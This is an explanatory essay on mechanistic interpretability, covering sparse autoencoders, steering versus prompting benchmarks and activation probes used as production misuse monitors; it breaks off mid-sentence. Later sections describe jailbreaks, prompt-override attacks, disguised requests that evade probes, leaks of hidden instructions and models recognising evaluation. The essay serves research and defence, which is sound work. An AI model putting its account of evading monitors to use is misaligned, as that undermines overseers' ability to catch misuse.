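# Mechanistic interpretability: a means of controlling AI models or of testing hypotheses about them?

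## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what is claimed for it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what those weights end up doing. Researchers try to work this out afterwards, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, describes its approach as finding the features, the interpretable building blocks a model uses, and then describing the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, state the aim more strongly, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

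Supporters of mechanistic interpretability make a practical claim, that its methods can improve or control models in use, and a scientific one, that the methods are mainly valuable for testing hypotheses about how networks compute. Both claims depend on the same few ideas about what goes on inside a model.

### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token.

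Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, it can carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the model has to predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's list of numbers into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

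Neither part overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to what was there before, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can write the activation after layer ℓ as a sum:

activation after layer ℓ = token embedding + all attention outputs up to ℓ + all MLP outputs up to ℓ

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The sum leaves out a normalisation step, which for any fixed input mostly just rescales the contributions. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what one component contributed, remove it, and observe how the later computation changes.

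### Features as directions

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers each, and the activation for some token is (2, 1). Suppose also that French text pushes activations in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is how far this activation lies along the French direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, real models encode concepts as directions, the length of an activation along a direction gives the concept's strength, and adding more of that direction shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept.

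The evidence does not support the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a model has corresponds to a direction. Barez and colleagues cite plenty of support for a weaker form, in which some concepts have directions. They also cite counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over several interacting dimensions or computes it through nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

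Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property, such as being in French, and for the direction that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind: the property is the content of a representation and the direction is its vehicle. Using "feature" only for the property is safer. For example, adding a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and the direction may not fully account for it.

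### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Early researchers looked for features in individual neurons, but they kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular, so a third must overlap with at least one of them, and measuring it also picks up part of any direction it overlaps. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, so the interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time.

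If that is how models store features, the task is to recover a long list of directions from the activations alone. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a list *z* with one entry per dictionary item, most of them zero. The matrix *D* holds the dictionary directions, and *Dz* is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

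loss = ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *z*, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a shorter description. If the dictionary in the toy model has five directions, including (0.6, 0.8) for French and (0.8, −0.6) for formal writing, the SAE can rewrite (2, 1) as 2 times the French direction plus 1 times the formal direction, with zeros for the other three entries in *z*. The reconstruction error is then zero and the penalty is 3λ.

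Researchers want few entries of *z* to be active, but the penalty adds up the entries' sizes because a count would give gradient-based training no slope to follow. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking every entry of *z* and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix those directions at length one. The penalty also shrinks the values of features that are present. Later designs such as the top-k SAE avoid this by keeping only the *k* largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

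The formula does not refer to meaning or to what the model does with the activation. People or other language models give a dictionary item a label, such as "French", by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and that label is a guess that still needs to be tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the reconstruction error as significant and reports no sign of it going away. Readable dictionary items also do not prove that superposition exists, since the same technique can find them in networks without it.

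During 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons and questioned whether SAEs are needed to interpret MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence, and that InceptionV1 looked hard to interpret because of architectural problems and weak tools. According to the paper, ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and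 the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if each neuron is readable, the full explanation of a single token can get longer as models grow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer on each token in one model, and its prediction loss rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as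 the smallest.

These results concern MLP neurons, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and so gives individual entries a special status. The residual stream has no such function, and its features can lie in any direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, researchers who study the stream still need a way to find directions, whether an SAE or something simpler.

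### Reading an activation and changing it

Four techniques recur throughout the field, and the toy activation (2, 1) is enough to tell them apart.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Given the activation (2, 1), it computes the score of 2 along the French direction, compares it with a threshold learned from labelled examples, and outputs "French". This does not change the activation, so the model runs as it would without the probe.

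Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs. Five times the French direction is (3, 4), so adding it changes the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5), and every later layer computes from the new numbers.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation at the same place in another run. If the activation is (2, 1) in the original run and (−1, 3) on an English text, the researcher replaces (2, 1) with (−1, 3) and checks whether the output changes language.

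Ablation removes all or part of an activation's contribution. The researcher can replace the whole activation with (0, 0) or with its average over many texts, or remove only the French part, which leaves (0.8, −0.6).

The probe only reads the activation, while the other three methods intervene. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about French, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses it.

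### What counts as "mechanistic"

That difference contributes to a long argument about the field's name. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal mechanisms inside the network. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to the token that came after it. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals. In the two cultural senses, "mechanistic" means either work from one particular community or all interpretability research on AI.

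The community formed partly by accident. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and OpenAI researchers first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier. When Olah's colleagues and followers moved on to language models, researchers in natural language processing had already been probing such models for years, and some complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. The resulting boundaries were sometimes odd. For example, a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper that Nanda credited with the technique.

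Barez and colleagues use something close to the narrow sense, in which a plain probe becomes mechanistic only once someone uses its direction to intervene. The Google DeepMind team says that its current programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the semantics do not matter. The definition matters a little for judging what the field can do, because someone who counts every probe as mechanistic will credit the field with successes that a stricter reader would assign to an older, simpler technique. The fairest course is to include any method that uses activations or weights, and then to say which method produced each result.

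### The two claims

The control claim is that current interpretability methods can improve a model's performance or control its behaviour in deployment. "Control" covers three activities. Monitoring uses activations to raise an alarm, for instance when a probe flags a dangerous request, without changing the model. Steering and ablation change activations as the model runs, and an operator can switch them off for the next user. Editing or further training changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone reverses it.

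Evidence for the control claim must come from a task that somebody wants done, under conditions close to real use, and must include a comparison with a baseline. Suppose a steering vector makes a model more polite. If the instruction "be polite" works as well and takes less effort, nobody has a reason to use the vector. The appropriate baseline depends on the kind of control, and may be a classifier that reads only the text, a well-written prompt, or ordinary fine-tuning. Without a baseline, an experiment can show that a method has an effect, but that isn't enough to support the control claim.

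According to the hypothesis-testing claim, the methods are mainly valuable for testing explanations of how a network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* builds this into its definition of the field, which requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. On this view, evidence comes from predictions that could have failed. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply. Whether ablation works better than a prompt doesn't matter for this test. The experiment does need a rival explanation that predicts a different result, because it cannot favour either explanation if both predict the same one. One rival is that removing any direction of similar strength would disrupt the model enough to stop it refusing. Ablating random directions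 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Both claims can be true. The control claim requires only that the methods work in deployment and are worth using there, while the hypothesis-testing claim, because it includes the word "main", is a judgement about where most of the value lies. Williams and colleagues think the field's primary aim is scientific understanding, but they also value mechanistic explanations for showing how a phenomenon might be changed. However, understanding and control can each occur without the other. A steering vector can work when nobody knows why, and a correct explanation can fail to give control because other parts of a network sometimes compensate when a researcher disables the part that normally does the job.

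## Does steering a model's activations work better than prompting it?

Steering is a good first test of whether interpretability helps control models, because the baseline, writing a prompt, takes almost no effort. In January 2025, prompting beat every steering method on the main benchmark, most of them by a wide margin. Trained steering methods have since caught up on small models, but they damage the rest of the answer more, and prompting still strikes a better balance between producing the intended change and preserving the rest of the answer. Steering works better than prompting when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions.

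### How a steering vector works

Steering changes an activation according to a short formula:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Researchers usually apply the same steering vector at every token in one layer. A negative strength pushes the model away from the concept.

The simplest way to get a vector is difference-in-means. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts that show a concept, averages them over texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose the activations are (4, 5) and (2, 5) on two French texts, and (1, 2) and (−1, 0) on two English ones. The averages are (3, 5) and (0, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the French direction from the earlier example.

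The vector contains everything that separates the two sets of texts, so if the French texts all happened to be recipes, it would also point towards cooking. Researchers must also decide which activations to average. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists the common options: the text can be a prompt, an answer or both, and the activations can come from the last token or from every token.

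Steering too strongly makes the text worse, probably because it weakens the other information in the activation. In the toy example, the activation (2, 1) scores 2 for French and 1 for formality, which has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Strength 5 raises the French score to 7 and strength 50 raises it to 52, while formality stays at 1. But before attention or an MLP reads the residual stream, the normalisation step rescales the whole activation to a standard size. The formality part falls from 45 percent of the activation's length without steering to 14 percent at strength 5 and 2 percent at strength 50. The parts that represent grammar, the user's question and the previous few words shrink in the same way, so later layers have a weaker signal to use when they predict the next token. Such extreme activations also lie outside the range that the model produced in training.

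### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the first large comparison of steering, prompting and fine-tuning. They tested two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were answers that another language model wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself.

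To score steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a model that answers every question with "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero. The team picked the best strength on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, which had no strength to choose, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept and the team put it in front of the instruction.

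The benchmark also tests detection, where each method has to recognise a concept in a passage. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some test passages were traps that used a related word in a different sense. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
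|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen on the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
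| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest on steering, and difference-in-means scored highest on detection, although its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so the passages can't have been very hard to classify.

A direction that detects a concept well can be useless for steering. In the table, the probe's direction separated passages almost perfectly, but pushing the model along it achieved almost nothing. The SAE features show a milder version of this gap. Choosing them on the training examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

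Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it is closer to steering because it edits activations and leaves the weights unchanged. If LoReFT is counted as an activation method, the best such method roughly matched prompting on the 2B model. On the 9B model it scored about 0.77, compared with 1.07 for prompting, because prompting improved much more with model size.

The SAE scores have turned out to be too low. The concepts came from automatically written labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. They still did worse than prompting, which had also improved with the simpler labels.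 Developers train these models to follow instructions, which may make the comparison seem unfair, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, but also gives anyone choosing a tool a reason to use prompting.

### Trained vectors catch up

Four later methods closed much of the gap, and they did it in different ways.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Earlier training made a single example answer more likely. With RePS, adding the vector should make the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and removing the vector's direction from the activations should do the reverse.

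Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a second network on about 16,000 concepts. It produces a steering vector from a written description of a concept and the steered model's activations, so a new concept needs no new training.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) introduce PSR, a steering method that imitates prompting. They ran a model over the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with the same strength at every token. PSR learns to set the strength at each token from that token's activation.

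In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the model's activations at only four tokens of the user's prompt, two at the start and two at the end, and did not steer them during the model's answer. They call this method PrOSV.

Each cell below gives the AxBench score for steering and then the score for prompting on the same concepts:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Larger models |
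|---|---|---|---|
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 / 0.731 | 0.892 / 1.075 | 1.230 / 1.486 (Gemma-3 12B); 1.269 / 1.547 (Gemma-3 27B) |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 0.742 / 0.731 | 1.091 / 1.075 | – |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 / 0.762 | 0.934 / 1.091 | – |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 / 0.731 | 1.120 / 1.075 | – |
| PrOSV | 0.803 / 0.698 | 0.905 / 1.075 | 1.102 / 1.060 (Qwen2.5-32B) |

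On the smallest model, a good trained vector now beats a prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the result depends on the method, and on the two Gemma-3 models, RePS does much worse than prompting. The larger models had only 100 concepts each, and the Gemma-3 models wrote longer answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others. HyperSteer can handle new concepts, but it matches prompting only on those it saw in training, which makes that ability much less appealing.

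AxBench also mainly tests something few people need, such as making an answer about sorting lists mention a bridge. Heyman and Vandeputte also ran a more practical test, in which a script checked whether answers obeyed formatting instructions. The version of PSR that did best on this test still did worse than prompting on three of four models. On Gemma-2-9B, it followed 71.9 percent of the instructions, compared with 85.7 percent for prompting. Combining a prompt with a single-layer version of PSR worked better than either alone. The combination followed between 83 and 93 percent of the instructions on the four models, compared with between 62 and 86 percent for a prompt alone, but made the answers slightly less coherent. If other tests show the same, steering may be more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement.

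According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, rather than with fine-tuning. One exception, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), reports AxBench scores on Gemma-2-2B of 0.914 for LoRA, a fine-tuning method, and 0.867 for a lighter trained method called a shift adapter. LoRA had scored only about 0.64 on that model in the original 2025 benchmark, so that low score may have had more to do with the training settings than with the method.

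### Reliability and side effects

Researchers had raised doubts about steering's reliability before AxBench. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that the same vector can work on some inputs and have the reverse effect on others. An average can hide this, since a vector that raises a behaviour by two points on seven inputs out of ten and lowers it by two points on the other three still shows an average gain of 0.8 points. That October, Anthropic published a study by Durmus and colleagues on using SAE features to reduce social bias. Later papers cite it as evidence that steering one concept can alter others, and that stronger steering harms a model's other abilities.

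Both studies came before the trained methods in the table, so their results may not apply to newer vectors. The more recent evidence suggests that training has reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

AxBench cannot settle this, because it checks only whether an answer includes the concept, is relevant and is fluent. A vector can do well on all three and still ruin the model's arithmetic. Bao and colleagues tested for this damage by steering models towards unrelated concepts while they solved school maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B got 97 percent right without steering, 93 percent with a prompt asking for the concept, about 79 percent with PrOSV, and about 7 percent with vectors that acted on every token. Prompts also did harm because mentioning an unrelated concept is a distraction however it is requested. The harm was especially clear on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting lowered accuracy from 79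 to 61 percent.

Steering methods can also get high AxBench scores despite producing poor answers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that when the benchmark counts only answers above a minimum rating for fluency and relevance, scores drop sharply once that minimum passes 1.2 out of 2. The methods with the strongest steering effects lose the most.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured knowledge, maths, refusals, social bias, truthfulness and text quality. Every activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. PSR was one such method, and an operator who needs the concept at full strength might accept its extra side effects. The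 comparison adds up eleven side effects with equal weight, but some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities, so someone who cares about only one of those abilities could reasonably rank the methods differently.

Yang and colleagues also examined what causes side effects. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on measures it did not target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. Random disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign in this way. The result fits the explanation that concepts are entangled, so that the direction for one partly overlaps with those for others.

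They then tested whether steering learned in English still worked when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The answers usually still expressed the concept, but they got worse. With difference-in-means on Gemma-2-2B, the concept score rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency was 0.26 points out of 2 in English and 0.58 in the other languages, which a check for the concept alone would have missed. Prompting kept all of its overall benefit in the other languages, PSR kept 92 percent and difference-in-means kept 46 percent.

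This test concerns a change of language and doesn't repeat Tan and colleagues' input-by-input check. An average over many instructions could still hide inputs on which the newer methods push the model in the wrong direction.

### Do better estimates lead to better interventions?

One hope for steering is that it will improve as researchers measure more accurately what each component does. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, puts that measurement problem into one equation:

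*y* = *Ax* + *w*

In the equation *y* = *Ax* + *w*, each row of *A* records which components the researcher changed and by how much, *x* holds the unknown effect of each component, *y* holds the measured changes in the output, and *w* is the part of *y* that *Ax* doesn't explain. Suppose raising two attention heads by one unit each changes the output by 3, and raising the first while lowering the second changes it by 1. The effects must then be 2 and 1. If the second head compensates when the first one changes, their effects no longer simply add, and the difference becomes part of *w*. The researcher then has to measure the effects of pairs of components as well.

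In a toy model with ten different estimators, Erramilli found that less accurate estimates went with worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In *ObserverBench* (2026), Erramilli reports a less clear-cut result from two language models, GPT-2-small and Qwen2.5-7B. Estimators that included pairs of components predicted the effects of new interventions better, but they didn't always choose better interventions. Training estimators directly on the loss from each choice led to losses 18.5 percent lower on GPT-2-small and 8.9 percent lower on Qwen than using the same information to predict average effects.

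Accurate predictions may not lead to good choices, because a prediction can be right on average while the effect varies widely from prompt to prompt. Some prediction errors are also harmless. If an intervention can move an activation in only two directions, a mistake about a third doesn't affect the outcome. These small experiments by a single author can't show how the estimates would perform in a product, but they agree with the AxBench result for probes, which detected concepts accurately but were almost useless for making the model produce them.

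### What steering offers that a prompt cannot

An operator can adjust the strength of a steering vector by a measured amount, but can only ask for "a little" or "a lot" of something in a prompt. Side effects generally grow with the vector's strength, which makes this control less useful.

Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to override an instruction. Wu and colleagues used their RePS vectors in reverse, to keep a concept out of a model's answers. In ordinary use, prompting the model to avoid the concept worked better, scoring 1.297 out of 2 on Gemma-3 12B against 1.035 for the vectors. They then tested 20 rules about the form and content of answers, with users telling the model to ignore its instructions. The prompt scored 0.427 when it came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after, while the vector scored 0.870. The vector adds no text to the conversation for the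 user to contradict. Prompts were easier to override in larger models, because a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to disregard earlier ones.

The advantage was smaller against another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking its rule. The vector did much better than instructions placed before the user's message and about as well as instructions placed after it, though the model tended to reveal the hidden instructions when they came after. Bao and colleagues also found prompting the easiest method to override, but the vectors that were hardest to override acted on every token and reduced maths performance the most.

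Steering also leaves the input text unchanged, which matters most in experiments, where a researcher may want to alter just one thing inside the model. Auditors use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers can also apply persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits, during training.

Steering a model requires access to its activations, which the company running a closed model has but its customers usually don't. All the comparisons with prompting above used open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and they tested methods on benchmarks, not in products with real users. The best-known public example of steering is Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Companies don't have to announce that they steer a model, so published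 research can't establish how many products depend on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAE steering, call it "controlled damage" and think that makes it less useful in production. They see more value in it for research, because if turning up a feature makes the model produce the topic on the feature's label, that is causal evidence that the label is right.

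## Are probes on activations useful monitors in deployed systems?

Probes cost less to run than the usual monitor, a second language model that reads every conversation and can double the cost of running the service. Steering had no such advantage over prompting, which costs almost nothing. In January 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a study of probes built for production. In both, the best results came from having a probe screen all traffic and a language model check what the probe flagged. This is good evidence that interpretability can be a means of controlling models, although the probes rely little on the field's more ambitious tools.

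### How a probe works and what it costs

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

In the toy model, a probe for French might have the weights (0.6, 0.8) and the constant −1. For the activation (2, 1), the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the probe gives a 73 percent chance that the text is French. For (−1, 0) the total is −1.6 and the probability is 17 percent.

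To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activations and adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a text that has the property and −log(1 − *p*) for one that doesn't. If the text that produced (2, 1) is French, the loss is 0.31. If it isn't, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers the probe's score for similar activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. A text has one activation per token, so the simplest probe for a whole text averages the totals over all its tokens before applying σ.

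Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

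### Screening in stages

Harmful requests are rare, and this makes even an accurate probe a poor judge by itself. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The probe catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A reviewer model catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

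| Set-up | Exchanges the reviewer reads | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 1,000,000 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Probe alone | 0 | 95 | 49,995 |
| Reviewer reads what the probe flags | 50,090 | about 86 | about 50 |

When the probe blocks exchanges on its own, only about one in 530 of those it blocks is harmful. If a tenth of the traffic were harmful, about two thirds of the blocked exchanges would be. Having the reviewer check only the exchanges that the probe flags cuts the reviewer's work by 95 percent, and running the probe on all million exchanges costs about as much as 50 reviews.

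Screening with the probe adds a few missed cases, since the reviewer never sees what the probe lets through. The large fall in wrongly blocked exchanges also depends on the two monitors making independent errors. If the same harmless exchanges trigger both, all 1,000 of the reviewer's false alarms could be among the 50,090 exchanges it reads, and screening would save money without reducing the number of wrongly blocked exchanges.

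### Finding a short request in a long prompt

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect when prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for help with cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so a monitor has to distinguish an attacker's request from a student's question about a famous breach or a developer's request to check code for weaknesses.

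Long prompts were the hardest problem. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request can take up only a few dozen of them. Suppose a probe scores 100 harmful tokens at 10 each in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and every other token at −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. As expected, the plain averaging probe missed 99 percent of the attacks in long prompts.

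Using the highest-scoring token instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens still has about a 59 percent chance of setting off the alarm. As a compromise, the team prefers a design that passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens, and uses the highest average. A stray token then has less influence on the result than a harmful sentence, which fills a window.

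The table below compares some of the probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. Lower is better in every column. The last column is a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Weighted error |
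|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window probe (preferred) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, short prompts only | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
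| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Highest-token probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training one on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling-window probe performed almost as well without that expense. The paper says at one point that a version of this probe outperforms all the language models, but the table doesn't show it outperforming Flash or Pro. The uncertainties are wide enough that "comparable", the word the paper uses elsewhere, is reasonable.

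The team then combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe decided cases that scored above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and sent the rest to a language model. When about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. The uncertainties again overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

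If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the preferred probe, with its false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent, would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught. This is a good reason to add a second check on the prompts it flags.

When a language model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the probe that Kramár and colleagues prefer missed 42 percent, while Flash missed 21 percent. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The study covers only what users send, not what the model writes back. Google has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed those probes. The accuracy figures come from the test sets, not from that deployment.

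### Judging an answer as the model writes it

Anthropic's system is instead designed to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It mainly targets universal jailbreaks, strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in one of these fields. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check the user's input and the model's output. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

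Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded because the question and the answer each looked harmless on its own. They switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. This was safer but used 50% more compute, so to reduce that they developed a linear probe that reads activations from all of the model's layers.

The probe has to produce a score at every token, because the system must be able to stop an answer partway through, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Many harmful exchanges open harmlessly, and a standard loss would penalise the probe for correctly classifying those openings as harmless. The team therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^(score), so that a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. With this weighting, the probe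 is penalised very little for classifying an opening as harmless but still heavily for a confident false alarm.

The probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of successful attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic paid to attack its models. This nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, though the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than averaging two language-model classifiers' scores. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the other language model's did, so the probe and the Haiku classifier could make up for more of each other's mistakes. This partly justifies the assumption of independence in the worked example.

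In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision rests on a weighted average, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic compared four systems:

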